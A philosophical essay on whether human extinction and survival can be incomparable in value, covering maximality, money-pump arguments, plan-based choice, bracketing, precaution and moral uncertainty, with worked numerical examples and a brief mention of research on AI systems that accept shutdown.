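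If the range of c had no limits in either direction, almost all prospects would be incomparable. In an example from Lederman and colleagues, one prospect gives everyone twice as much welfare as another but makes it very slightly more likely that a second person exists. Without limits on c, the prospect with twice the welfare isn't better. Two prospects would be comparable only if they had exactly the same expected number of people. Nearly every policy changes that number a little, so hardly any policy would be worse than another. This is a strong reason to limit the range, even for someone who welcomes some incomparability.

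Adding Negative Dominance reduces the range to a single level. Suppose it runs from 0 to 4 and f leaves welfare unchanged:

| Outcome or prospect | Value at c = 0 | Value at c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One person at 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Two people at 2 | 4 | −4 |
| Three people at 2, 2.1 and 2.1 | 6.2 | −5.8 |
| Even chance of the one or the three | 4.1 | −3.9 |

The even chance is worth 0.1 more than two people at every critical level, so it is better, as Personal Good requires if a coin toss again decides who the second person is. But the outcomes with one person and with three are each incomparable with the outcome with two, so Negative Dominance implies that the even chance is not better. A similar example exists for any range with more than one critical level. If all the principles hold, there is therefore only one critical level, and every pair of outcomes is comparable.

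That would end the permissive view as far as it depends on neutral lives, but extinction would not necessarily be worse than survival. In the earlier example, with a hundred trillion future people at an average of 15 and f again leaving welfare unchanged, survival is better if the single critical level is below about 15.0024, and extinction is better if it is above. The theorem does not determine the level, and if it were 20, maximality would forbid preventing extinction. Ruling that out requires an argument about the value of lives, rather than about risk, that people at level 15 do not make the world worse.

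The theorem also assumes that lifetime welfare can be ranked precisely, so its derivation of a critical range doesn't cover cases where the exchange rate between happiness and suffering is imprecise. The argument about the artist and the banker does cover these cases, because it still works if we replace them with Thornley's turbulent life and drab life. Anyone who thinks those two lives are incomparable must again reject Negative Dominance, Personal Good or one of the supporting assumptions.

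Tarsney and colleagues show that if all outcomes are comparable, then, given a few more assumptions, so are all prospects that have finitely many outcomes and whose probabilities are exact fractions. But if probabilities are imprecise because the evidence supports only a set of probability functions, as Mogensen and DiGiovanni believe, a policy does not correspond to a single such prospect, so the result does not imply that every pair of policies is comparable.

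## Is it a flaw in a theory that it permits so much?

A theory on which survival and extinction are incomparable may withstand the arguments about risk and still seem to permit too much. Some critics find it incredible that saving humanity and letting it die out could both be permissible. Others complain that a theory that permits so much doesn't help anyone choose, or point out that someone can take one permitted step after another and end up worse off on every valuation. These objections need separate answers, because a good answer to the one about permitted steps would not make the verdict on extinction easier to believe.

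### Is the verdict incredible?

Because incomparability is not equality, a small benefit from extinction, such as sparing one person a headache, would not oblige anyone to let humanity die out. But letting humanity die out for that reason would still be permissible, and many people will find even that incredible.

For Broome, the conflict between neutrality about new lives and the intuition that extinction is very bad is a reason to question both. He goes on to reject neutrality, but the conflict alone does not show which intuition is mistaken.

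The intuition about extinction also has more than one source. Mogensen observes that the deaths of billions cannot be all that makes extinction seem so terrible, because billions will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The main difference seems to be that, if humanity survives, other people will live on after them. Philosophers disagree about how much that matters. David Benatar holds that it would be better if there were no more people. Todd May thinks we should take seriously the idea that extinction would be desirable, because humans torment so many animals and will probably continue to. This disagreement makes the badness of a peaceful extinction a doubtful test for theories, though it does not make the permissive verdict true. But pessimism about the future does not justify killing the eight billion people now alive. If a theory allows future lives to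 cancel those deaths, we have more reason to revise the theory than to accept the killing.

Broome also calls it "incredible" that global warming might not be bad on the whole. Rabinowicz asks whether that is any harder to believe than what Broome's own theory implies, which is that it is indeterminate whether such events are good or bad. This is a fair reply to Broome, but not to someone whose theory ranks every pair of outcomes.

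Those theories have strange implications about extinction too. Broome writes in *Counting the cost of global warming* (1992) that total and average utilitarianism differ most over extinction. Extinction is an inconceivable disaster if only total welfare matters, because it eliminates the welfare of everyone who would have lived, but it may be an improvement if only average welfare matters. Suppose that the first hundred billion people in history have an average welfare of 10, and that a hundred trillion more would have an average of 9. Survival would bring the average for all of history down to about 9.001. On the average view, it would therefore be better if everyone stopped having children, even though the future people would have had good lives. Mogensen notes that this view also implies that adding some lives of pure suffering can be better than adding a larger number of lives well worth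 living.

Total utilitarianism may do no better, depending on the facts. In the earlier example, the future contained 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering. If one unit of suffering cancels out exactly 2.6 units of happiness, the future is worth −4, and a total utilitarian must try to prevent it unless doing so would cause more than 4 units of harm. So a precise theory can require people to end humanity where an imprecise one would only permit it. Maximality requires people to hasten extinction only if every valuation favours it, which gives some protection against a mistaken valuation. But it also forbids hastening extinction only if some alternative is better on every valuation, so a mistaken valuation can remove a prohibition that ought to be there.

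### Does the theory give too little guidance?

Broome compares precautions against extinction to lifeboats. Very few ships sink, but sinking without lifeboats would be so bad that ships should carry them despite the cost. The economist Martin Weitzman similarly argued that the possibility of catastrophe is the main reason to take strong action against climate change. But this reasoning applies only to events that are bad. If extinction is incomparable with survival, even after counting the deaths it would involve, the lifeboat argument provides no decisive reason to take precautions against it.

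This kind of problem is not limited to theories that judge actions by their consequences. Andersson and Herlitz point out in *Value Incommensurability* (2022) that it also affects the view that people should do what they have most reason to do. That view gives no guidance when the reasons for one act are neither stronger than, weaker than, nor equal to the reasons for another.

In *Weighing Lives*, Broome admitted that the difference between vagueness and incomparability matters little in practice, because knowing how to choose is "just as difficult" either way. Rabinowicz quotes this to show that Broome's theory guides action no better than his own. He agrees that it is hard to say how people should choose between incomparable options, and adds only that he has made some tentative suggestions elsewhere. Showing that the two theories share this difficulty is enough for his argument against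 Broome, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to spend money on preventing extinction.

Maximality forbids more than a common objection suggests. The objection is that it makes nearly everything permissible, because one option rarely does better than another on every valuation and every probability function. But any permissible policy has countless worse versions that waste money or cause needless pain, and maximality forbids those. In the earlier example, it even forbade doing nothing once people could reduce future suffering. This reply is weaker if probabilities are also imprecise, since even the money saved by avoiding waste may then have unpredictable effects on the far future.

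How much maximality permits also depends on which valuations are in the set. If the highest admissible exchange rate in the example were 2.4 instead of 4, making survival less likely would be wrong. Someone who thinks the theory permits too much can therefore argue that the higher rates are unreasonable, but they need a reason other than wanting a more definite answer.

People can also agree about what to do without agreeing about value. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears argue that we may already know enough to choose climate policies responsibly before philosophers settle how to value population change, and that further progress in population ethics might not make much difference. Similarly, the valuations in a set could all rank cutting emissions above not cutting them, and then their differences about extinction wouldn't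 matter to that choice. However, greedy neutrality makes such agreement less likely whenever a policy changes how many people will live.

More definite guidance would not always be better. If we again leave aside the harm to people who would die, someone who uses an exchange rate of 2.4 in the example must try to save humanity, while someone who uses 2.6 must try to end it. Both know exactly what to do, but if no fact about value favours 2.4 over 2.6, the second person is working to end humanity because of an arbitrary choice of number.

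Mogensen defends maximality on similar grounds, quoting Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele's remark that the rule "does not contrive a preference" where options are incommensurable. Any stricter rule that ranks options in pairs by their expected values must sometimes rank one above another even though some probability function in the set does not. Γ-maximin, which compares only the lowest expected values, does this by treating the most pessimistic estimate for each option as if it were correct. Bradley and Steele show that it can even require people to pay to avoid free information. Maximality sometimes permits this but does not require it.

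Another of Mogensen's examples, from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, suggests that permissiveness can be an advantage. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Offered a choice between $100 for drawing red and $100 for drawing black, many people choose red, because they know its chance. Offered a choice between $100 for "red or yellow" and $100 for "black or yellow", many choose "black or yellow" for the same reason. No single probability of drawing black can justify both strict preferences, because the first requires it to be less than a third and the second requires it to be more. Maximality permits both choices. If it is reasonable to prefer known chances, a rule that forbids this pattern is too strict.

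A theory that gives little guidance may still be true. If there is no fact about which of two outcomes is better, a true theory of value will not rank them, however useful a ranking would be. People can also follow maximality, by choosing any option that no alternative is better than. It therefore meets the objection that a moral theory must be one people can follow, because morality exists to guide action. van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) likewise argue in *Small amendment arguments* that small-improvement arguments need not show any problem for the possibility of rational choice. On their analysis, the arguments arguably do so only if the underlying ranking is complete.

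People do not generally expect morality to settle every choice. Mogensen begins with the common-sense view that donors have wide latitude in choosing between minimally decent charities. Theron Pummer and Joe Horton disagree, arguing that even when giving is optional, a donor who gives must choose the charity that will help others most, unless there is a good personal reason to choose another. Many people would accept wide latitude between charities but not between saving and ending humanity. They object to this particular permission, so answering them requires an argument about the value of extinction.

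### Permitted steps that add up to a loss

Suppose humanity has a 0.8 chance of survival, and someone can raise it to 0.9 by using resources that could have relieved some pain. Leaving that pain unrelieved loses 1 unit of value at every exchange rate. Later, the same person can give up another unit to bring the chance back down to 0.8.

| Result | Value at a rate of 1 | Value at a rate of 4 |
|---|---|---|
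| Leave the chance at 0.8 | 48 | −48 |
| Pay once, for a chance of 0.9 | 53 | −55 |
| Pay twice, for a chance of 0.8 | 46 | −50 |

Taking the first step is incomparable with taking neither, and taking both is incomparable with taking only the first. If we judge each step separately, maximality permits both. But someone who takes both steps has the same chance of survival as at the start and is 2 units worse off on every valuation.

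Imprecise probabilities can lead to a similar mistake. Mogensen discusses a case from the philosopher Adam Elga in which a person knows that someone will offer them two bets. The first pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the second pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who accepts both is certain to gain $5. Suppose the probability of the claim is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Each bet then has an expected value between −$2.50 and $7.50, so maximality permits the person to decline each one, even though declining both means passing up a certain $5. Mogensen notes that to call declining both irrational, we have to deny that a sequence of choices is rational whenever each choice in it is.

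A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what they could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses them to argue that rational preferences have no gaps. The payments to raise and then lower the chance of survival have the structure of what he calls the Single-Souring Money Pump. Gustafsson acknowledges that this pump would not reliably exploit anyone, because the person might stop after the first payment.

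Gustafsson still thinks that someone who makes both payments has acted irrationally, and that at least one of the payments must therefore have been irrational. He argues that it can't be the second, because by then the person can no longer leave the chance at 0.8 for free. Having passed up that option is a sunk cost, and only the remaining options should matter. So the first payment must be the mistake. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person does later, so the first payment is irrational even for someone who never makes the second.

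Applied to extinction, this means that nobody should pay to make survival more likely, or less likely, if they will later be able to pay to undo the change. It is hard to see why merely being able to waste money later should make it wrong to protect humanity now.

Gustafsson then constructs a series of offers that does force a loss on anyone who takes this precaution. In the version below, the person starts with a 0.8 chance of survival, receives the offers in order, and knows the whole series in advance. Accepting an offer ends the series.

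| Choice | Result | Value at a rate of 1 | Value at a rate of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept offer 1 | Chance of 0.8, at a cost of 1 | 47 | −49 |
| Accept offer 2 | Chance of 0.8, at a cost of 2 | 46 | −50 |
| Accept offer 3 | Chance of 0.9, for free | 54 | −54 |
| Accept offer 4 | Chance of 0.9, at a cost of 1 | 53 | −55 |
| Refuse every offer | Chance of 0.8, for free | 48 | −48 |

The person reasons backwards from the end:

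1. At offer 4, accepting and refusing are incomparable, so the person might do either.
2. Refusing offer 3 might therefore lead to paying for a chance of 0.9 that was available for free, and it can't lead to anything better than offer 3. As a precaution, the person would accept offer 3.
3. At offer 2, the choice is then between a chance of 0.8 at a cost of 2 and a chance of 0.9 for free. These are incomparable, so the person might do either.
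4. Refusing offer 1 might therefore lead to paying 2 units to stay at 0.8, and it can't lead to anything better than offer 1. As a precaution, the person accepts offer 1.

The person pays a unit to stay at 0.8, although refusing every offer would have had the same result for free.

The reasoning fails if people can trust themselves not to make the later mistakes. Someone who remembers refusing a chance of 0.9 for free can decide not to pay for it afterwards, and then offer 4 is no threat. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, emphasises that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions, and argues that a crucial one is likely to be false. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum question about Gustafsson's earlier argument against cyclic preferences, objects that the victim seems to have no memory and to treat each choice as the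 last. The person facing the four offers does look ahead, but ignores what they have already refused.

Even a successful money pump would show only that a rational person's preferences have no gaps, not that value has none. On Rabinowicz's account, two outcomes are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one. One person could therefore have complete preferences that favour survival, and another could have complete preferences that favour extinction. Both sets of preferences could be permissible, and neither person would pay to raise the chance of survival and then lower it again. Gustafsson's requirement is also modest in that people need only be disposed to rank any two options they compare, and need not have compared every pair already.

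### Choosing whole plans

People can avoid these losses without filling the gaps in their preferences if they judge whole plans instead of single steps. Paying to raise the chance of survival and then paying to lower it again is worse than doing neither, so maximality applied to plans forbids it. A person who makes the first payment may keep the higher chance but may not pay again to undo it.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, written in support of a proposal for AI systems that willingly shut down, develops this idea formally. It starts from the philosopher Richard Bradley's rule of strong maximality, which eliminates every option that is worse than another, and then any remaining option that is exactly as good as an eliminated one. If betterness is transitive, as it is in the model with a set of valuations, the second step eliminates nothing more, because any option exactly as good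 as an eliminated one is itself worse than another option. The important addition is a rule for choices over time, which excludes any currently acceptable plan that was worse, at an earlier point, than another currently acceptable plan.

The article proves that people who follow this rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, whether they pick a favourite plan afresh at each step or predict their own later choices and reason backwards from them. Strong maximality without the reference to earlier plans does not give the same guarantee to people who reason backwards. For people who pick afresh, the result under uncertainty also requires that the probability of an event does not depend on what they plan to do after it. Someone who settles on an undominated plan and sticks to it avoids these losses automatically.

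The article uses the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water to answer the worry that the rule will gradually turn incomplete preferences into complete ones. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was free to go either way at the start. Similarly, someone may permissibly choose either a plan to save humanity or a plan to hasten its end. The rule stops them from switching between the two at a sure loss.

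Gustafsson's complaint about sunk costs still has some force. Under the rule, someone who did not pay to raise humanity's chance of survival may pay a unit to lower it from 0.9 to 0.8, while someone who did pay to raise it may not, even though the effect on humanity would be the same. This difference is odd if only future consequences matter. It is less odd if the rule is about what makes a person's choices rational over time, since only the person who raised the chance would be wasting their own earlier payment.

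That defence doesn't help when different people take the steps. One generation might give up some value to make survival more likely, and the next might give up some to reverse the change. Each generation follows a permissible plan, but together they lose 2 units on every valuation. The same happens if two people alive today work against each other, as the person preventing extinction and the person hastening it do in the original puzzle. Individual planning cannot prevent this loss, although the people involved would have a reason to reach an agreement.

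Judging whole plans can also forbid more than judging single acts does. Suppose that news will arrive about how happy the future would be. It is equally likely to be good, in which case survival would bring 102 units of happiness, or bad, in which case it would bring 98. Suffering would be 40 either way. The news is too weak to settle whether survival is better than extinction. After good news the future is worth 62 at a rate of 1 and −58 at a rate of 4, and after bad news it is worth 58 and −62. So whatever the news, maximality permits someone to raise the chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.9, leave it alone or lower it to 0.7. The plans compare differently:

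| Plan | Value at a rate of 1 | Value at a rate of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the chance whatever the news | 54 | −54 |
| Do nothing whatever the news | 48 | −48 |
| Lower the chance whatever the news | 42 | −42 |
| Raise it after good news, lower it after bad | 48.2 | −47.8 |

Following the news leaves the overall chance of survival at 0.8 but makes survival more likely when the future would be happier, which makes it better than doing nothing on both valuations. Tossing a coin to decide whether to raise or lower the chance has exactly the same value as doing nothing, but using a coin that gives even a little information about how happy the future would be is better. So although each act of doing nothing is permissible on its own, the plan of doing nothing whatever happens is not.

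It is therefore harder to show that every plan is permissible than to show that every individual act is. There are far more plans than acts, and a plan that ignores all evidence about the future may be worse than some alternative. But a plan to raise the chance of survival whatever the evidence is still permissible, and so is a plan to lower it, so this argument gives no grounds for forbidding attempts to end humanity.

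The improvement over doing nothing is also easily lost. If changing the chance of survival uses up more than 0.2 units of value, following the news is worse than doing nothing on both valuations. The result also depends on a precise probability of good news. Suppose the probability is instead anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. With a probability of 0.4 and an exchange rate of 1, following the news is worth 1 unit less than doing nothing. The same is true with a probability of 0.6 and a rate of 4. The two plans are then incomparable, and it is again permissible to do nothing, whatever the news.

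## What else could decide between options that are incomparable in value?

Even if no policy on extinction has a better prospect than the others, some policies may be wrong for other reasons. Greaves and Ord point out in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that a ranking of outcomes is only part of a moral theory. One person might always aim for the best outcome, while another aims for it only by means that violate nobody's rights. Most moral theories give some weight to how good outcomes are, but many also consider other things.

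### Duties to people who are alive

Most people think it is wrong to kill innocent people without their consent, even if their deaths would not make the world worse. Someone who accepts this duty not to kill can believe that survival and extinction are incomparable in value and still condemn starting a deadly pandemic. The duty also applies to actions that only make extinction more likely. If everyone alive would die in the catastrophe, lowering humanity's chance of survival by ten percentage points kills 800 million people on average.

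Few people think the duty not to kill is absolute, and many would permit killing one person if that were the only way to prevent something far worse. If extinction and survival are incomparable, it is hard to claim this exception for hastening extinction, because extinction would have to be much better than survival, and it is not better at all. If "better" is vague instead, the exception is harder to rule out. In the earlier example, survival is worth −60 at an exchange rate of 4, so on that sharpening of "better", extinction might prevent enough harm for the exception to apply. It would then be indeterminate whether the killing was wrong.

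The duty not to kill does not forbid Glover's infertility pill if everyone takes it freely. Secretly adding it to the water supply would be seriously wrong because it would deprive people of a choice, not because it would kill them.

Failing to prevent extinction usually violates, at most, a duty to rescue people, which most people think is weaker than the duty not to kill. The duty of rescue gives people a strong reason to reduce the risk but, as in Setiya's comparison, it may favour saving people from other dangers instead. A catastrophe three centuries away threatens nobody alive today. People have reason to protect those who will be alive when it comes, but under this duty the reason is like the one they have to prevent a very large accident, and the loss of all later generations does not strengthen it. If the duty of rescue leaves people free to choose whom they help, it also permits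 them to work against suffering.

The main difficulty for such duties is risk. Driving to work slightly increases the chance that somebody will die, and saving a child may lead to deaths in the distant future. A duty never to risk killing anyone would forbid nearly everything. The duty can therefore cover only deaths that people intend, or that they can foresee with some minimum probability, and it is unclear what that minimum is. Intentionally releasing a pandemic violates any plausible version of the duty, but whether research with a small chance of accidentally causing one also violates it depends on the minimum.

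### Setting aside effects that nobody can compare

A donor who cannot tell whether paying for bed nets or for a sick child's wish would be better for distant generations might decide to ignore those generations. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, turn this common-sense response into a rule. In their version of Mogensen's example, the nets are worth 10 units to one child and the wish is worth 1 unit to another. The future is worth 50 units, or −100 if resources run out. The probability that they run out is 0.3 if the donor pays for the wish, and anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 for the nets. The wish therefore has an expected value of 6, while the expected value of the nets is anywhere from −60 to 15, so neither is better. If the donor ignores the future, the nets are better, because they are worth 10 units and the wish is worth 1.

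The simplest version of the rule, bottom-up bracketing, considers each person separately. It leaves out everyone for whom the two options are incomparable and adds up the effects on the rest. But this can favour an option that is certain to do less good. Suppose the first option gives Ann 1 unit and gives 10 units to Bob if some event happens, or to Carol if it doesn't. The second gives Ann nothing and gives 20 units to Carol if the event happens, or to Bob if it doesn't. If the probability of the event could be anything from 0 to 1, the options are incomparable for both Bob and Carol. The rule therefore leaves them out and favours the first option because it is better for Ann, although the second produces 20 units instead of 11 whatever happens.

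Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing. This rule considers each group of people for whom the options are comparable when the effects on all its members are added together, but would become incomparable if anyone else joined. Under this rule, if the same option is better for every such group, people should choose it. In the last example, the only such group is all three people together, so the rule favours the second option. In the donor example, the only such group is the two children.

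The rule was designed for imprecise probabilities, but it can also be applied to a set of valuations. Suppose extinction would cost people now alive 10 units on every valuation, and that a future with 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering would follow survival. Raising the chance of survival by ten percentage points has these effects:

| Effect | Value at a rate of 1 | Value at a rate of 4 |
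|---|---|---|
| On people now alive | +1 | +1 |
| On future happiness | +10 | +10 |
| On future suffering | −4 | −16 |
| Total | +7 | −5 |

If we divide the effects into present and future, the future ones add up to 6 at one rate and −6 at the other, so under the rule we set them aside and count only the benefit to people now alive. Saving humanity is then better than doing nothing, and hastening extinction is worse. Reducing future suffering without changing the chance of survival is still better than doing nothing, because it is better on both valuations even when we count everyone. But it is not as good as saving humanity, because their future effects are incomparable and only saving humanity benefits people now alive.

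The result changes if we count future happiness and future suffering as separate effects. The effects on people now alive and future happiness form one group, which favours saving humanity with a total of 11 at both rates. The effects on people now alive and future suffering form another, which favours ending it with totals of −3 and −15. Adding the remaining effect to either group would make the policies incomparable. Because the two groups favour different policies, the rule no longer ranks one above the other.

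Dividing the effects by person may cause the same disagreement, since some future people will be happy and others miserable. It also requires comparing a person's life with never existing, a comparison some philosophers think is meaningless. Kollin and colleagues suggest that dividing effects by regions of space and time may work better. That would make it easy to set the far future aside, but it is hard to see why a region of space should matter morally apart from the people and animals in it.

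Even the division into present and future has a consequence that many people will reject. In Roberts's version of Glover's case, the pill raises the welfare of people now alive from 8 to 10. If survival and extinction are incomparable because of future people, then under the rule we set those people aside, and everyone must take the pill. But incomparability was supposed to mean that a small benefit would not decide between the options. The philosopher Brian Hedden objects to principles like this one on the same grounds, arguing that if the reasons concerning one person do not exactly balance, there is no tie for another person's interests to break. Kollin and colleagues reply that this assumes a particular view of how reasons combine, and that on the bottom-up version, incomparable effects on a person provide no reason either way. Their reply shows the rule is consistent, but it does not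 make the verdict on the pill more plausible.

Bracketing can also rank options in a circle. This example uses numbers from Kollin and colleagues and takes present and future people as the two groups. Nothing is known about how likely the event is.

| Policy | Present people | Future people if an event occurs | Future people if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
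| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

A ranks above B, because their effects on the future are incomparable and A is better for the present. B ranks above C for the same reason. But C is better than A for the future whatever happens, by enough to outweigh the loss to the present, so C ranks above A. Kollin and colleagues respond by changing the rule for choosing, so that an option is forbidden only if some alternative ranks above both that option and everything that option ranks above. This makes all three policies permissible. To prevent sure losses over time, they first exclude plans that involve choosing something worse by the ordinary standard, and only then apply bracketing.

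They think that bracketing favours near-term causes over attempts to influence the far future. Those attempts include many efforts to prevent extinction, which might backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and research on new pathogens could help someone make a weapon. If it is unclear whether such an effort makes even people alive today safer, bracketing gives no reason to prefer it to doing nothing. Bracketing counts more decisively against hastening extinction by methods that plainly work.

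### Applying a second criterion

A less radical approach is to discard any option that is worse in value than an available alternative, then choose whichever remaining option does best by another criterion. Herlitz (2019) analyses theories of this kind in *Nondeterminacy, two-step models and justified choice*. The political philosopher Norman Daniels, for example, thinks that when principles for ranking health policies don't determine which policy to choose, policymakers should decide through a deliberative process.

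In the earlier example with four policies, the first step eliminates doing nothing, because reducing suffering is better. The result of the second step depends entirely on the criterion:

- Saving the most people now alive favours making survival more likely.
- Minimising future suffering favours making survival less likely, which leaves 28 units on average, compared with 31.2 for reducing suffering and 36 for making survival more likely.
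- Leaving humanity's chances as they are favours reducing suffering.

So a two-step theory rules out hastening extinction only if its second criterion does, and the choice of that criterion needs a justification.

The criterion can also make people's choices inconsistent. Herlitz (2022), in *Nondeterminacy and Reasonable Choice*, gives an example with three wines. A Chablis is more enjoyable than a Pinot Grigio, but neither is better than, worse than or equal to a Bordeaux in enjoyment. The Pinot Grigio is the most environmentally friendly, followed by the Bordeaux and then the Chablis. Someone who cares first about enjoyment and then about the environment rejects the Pinot Grigio because the Chablis is more enjoyable, then chooses the Bordeaux over the Chablis on environmental grounds. But if the shop has no Chablis, enjoyment no longer rules out the Pinot Grigio, and they choose it over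 the Bordeaux because it is more environmentally friendly. Removing the Chablis therefore makes the Bordeaux the wrong choice, which violates a common requirement of rationality that an acceptable option should remain acceptable when other options disappear.

Herlitz proposes limiting the second criterion to ways of making the first more precise. A drinker might decide that light wines are more enjoyable than rich ones. The Chablis and the Pinot Grigio would then both be better than the Bordeaux, and the inconsistency would disappear. In the case of extinction, people would choose an exchange rate between happiness and suffering and act on it, as on Williams's account. This makes each person's choices consistent, but it excludes criteria such as saving the most people now alive, which could have made it impermissible for anyone to hasten extinction.

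A duty not to kill can avoid both problems if it is applied first, with maximality then applied to the remaining options. The duty excludes the same options whatever else is available, so removing an option never makes another one unacceptable. This order also gives the duty priority over value, as most people who believe in the duty understand it. The exception for preventing something far worse complicates this, because whether it applies can depend on the alternatives, and so the duty may not always exclude the same options.

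### Committing to an option

In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang again attributes hard choices to parity. She thinks that when the reasons people already have, which she calls "given" reasons, do not settle such a choice, they can create a new reason for one option by committing to it. Someone who commits to a musical career then has more reason to pursue it than before, although the career itself is no better.

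This differs from picking an option at random. Chang thinks that even after someone has listed every acceptable way to settle a hard choice, there is still a question about how to settle it, and picking arbitrarily does not answer that question. Her view also explains why people who have spent years working to prevent extinction, or who have committed themselves to reducing suffering, need not reconsider whenever another cause becomes slightly more attractive.

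In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang herself asks how willing something could create a reason for it, and argues that appeals to social practices, moral principles, human interests or values do not answer the question. In *What is it to be a Rational Agent?* (2021), she uses the idea of metaphysical grounding, on which one fact holds in virtue of another, to explain how people could literally create reasons. Someone who rejects this explanation can still accept that commitments have practical benefits, such as preventing people from wasting effort by changing course.

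Even if commitments do create reasons, they can create reasons to end humanity as well as reasons to save it. If the given reasons leave both options open, one person can commit to saving humanity and another to ending it. Unlike a commitment to music, which mostly affects the musician's own life, a commitment to ending humanity affects billions of people who have not made it. That is a good reason to deny that private commitment could justify hastening extinction, but it comes from what people owe to others, not from Chang's account of commitment.

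A society could decide through public deliberation. Herlitz and Sadek (2021) argue that when independent criteria do not settle a social choice, deliberation should generate new reasons that can rank the alternatives. Most people would presumably decide against ending humanity, but they would still have to argue about how much to spend on preventing extinction and how much on reducing suffering. Future people and animals could not take part, even though the disagreement is largely about how good or bad their lives will be.

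### Precaution and keeping options open

Extinction is permanent, which may seem a reason to avoid it when its value is unclear. Stewart has proved a second result, about a weaker precautionary principle that does not cover acts with equal risks. This principle applies when each of two acts has just one catastrophic outcome, neither catastrophe is preferable to the other, and neither is too unlikely to matter. An act is then unacceptable if it is sufficiently more likely than the other to end in catastrophe.

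Stewart shows that this principle is inconsistent with even one exception. An exception is a pair of acts with the same possible outcomes, only one of which is catastrophic, where the act sufficiently more likely to lead to catastrophe is still acceptable. The principle forbids exactly what the exception permits, so the proof is short. Like the first proof, it does not assume that the two acts are comparable.

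The extinction example contains an exception of this kind. The probability of extinction is 0.3 if we make survival less likely and 0.1 if we make it more likely, and maximality permits both options. Anyone who counts extinction as a catastrophe, and 0.3 as sufficiently more than 0.1, has to give up either precaution or maximality. Keeping precaution and giving up maximality would rule out making survival less likely, but only for someone who has a reason to count extinction, and not survival, as the catastrophe.

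Stewart also describes a way to combine the two kinds of reasoning, in which people first discard options that are not E-admissible and then apply Γ-maximin, choosing the remaining option whose lowest expected value is highest. With the original three policies and rates of 1 and 4, this requires hastening extinction, as Γ-maximin does on its own. If we score doing nothing as 0 instead, both other policies are permissible. Stewart contrasts this with a proposal by Bartha and coauthors that puts avoiding catastrophe first and expected value second. The proposal would forbid hastening extinction, but again only if extinction counts as the catastrophe.

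Another argument for caution is that extinction is irreversible, whereas people who survive can still stop having children if they discover that the future will be bad. In an earlier example, survival led with equal probability to a good future, with 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, or a bad one, with 40 and 60. Survival was worth 30 at an exchange rate of 1 and −10 at a rate of 2. If people could recognise the bad future in advance and peacefully end humanity before it began, survival would be worth 40 at the first rate and 30 at the second, which is better than extinction at both rates.

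The option to stop a bad future adds 10 units of value at an exchange rate of 1 and 40 at a rate of 2, so its own value is imprecise. This does not matter if the value is large enough at every rate, but that depends on how likely people are to use the option. If the good and bad futures are equally probable, the chance that people would stop the bad one must be above 0.25 for survival to be better than extinction at a rate of 2. If the probability of the good future is only 0.3, that chance must be above about 0.68. People who expected to do well in a bad future might refuse to stop it, and the animals that suffered in it would have no say. At rates above 5, even the good future has negative value, so there is no benefit in waiting to find out which future is coming.

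The argument is more persuasive to someone who is uncertain about the facts. People can learn more about how much suffering the future will contain, but they cannot discover the exchange rate by waiting if there is no fact about what it is.

### Weighing moral theories by how likely they are

Someone might also be unsure whether value is imprecise at all. Greaves and Ord propose treating uncertainty about moral theories like uncertainty about facts. For each option, a person multiplies the value each theory assigns to it by their confidence in that theory, then adds up the results. This can favour an option that most of the theories rank lower, if much more is at stake according to the theories that rank it higher.

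Population size gives some theories this kind of influence. Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident that only people who already exist count, and 1 per cent confident in the total view, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare. Glover's pill gives existing people 16 billion extra units of welfare in total. If it also prevents a hundred trillion lives at level 10, the loss on the total view is 1,000 trillion units. One per cent of that is 10 trillion, over six hundred times the benefit to existing people, so the person should reject the pill. Greaves and Ord show that, across a fairly wide range of theories, large enough populations make the total view decisive even for someone who thinks it is probably false.

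They add that a theory with a different critical level may decide the matter instead. Suppose someone splits their confidence between critical levels of 0 and 20, and future people will live at level 15. Averaging the two theories is then the same as using the average critical level. Survival is better if the person's confidence in the level of 20 is below about 75 per cent, and extinction is better if it is above that. Averaging removes the incomparability, but it can either forbid or require hastening extinction.

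Averaging across theories also requires a common scale. Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident that one unit of happiness offsets one unit of suffering, and 1 per cent confident that it takes 1,000. A future with 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering is worth 60 on the first theory. If the theories agree about the value of happiness, that future is worth −39,900 on the second, and the average weighted by confidence is about −340. If they agree about the badness of suffering instead, it is worth −39.9 on the second, and the average is about 59. The same beliefs therefore favour ending humanity on one scale and saving it on the other. Greaves and Ord describe several ways to choose a scale but do not defend any of them.

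Theories that leave some options incomparable create a further problem. Suppose one theory values survival at exactly 20 units more than extinction, while another gives a range from −60 to 60. If a person averages the two theories, weighted by their confidence in each, survival comes out better across the whole range only if their confidence in the second theory is below 25 per cent. Above that, survival and extinction are incomparable in the overall ranking too. Greaves and Ord leave such theories out of their analysis, although they have some sympathy for them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss incomparability in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), in the same chapter as the problem of unlikely theories with enormous stakes.

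One way to stop incomparability from spreading is to bracket theories instead of effects, ignoring any theory that makes the options incomparable overall and following the rest. Someone who is 90 per cent confident in such a theory, and 10 per cent confident that killing is wrong whatever the outcome, would have a decisive reason not to release a pandemic. But if the remaining 10 per cent were in a theory that requires minimising suffering above all else, this method could require releasing it.
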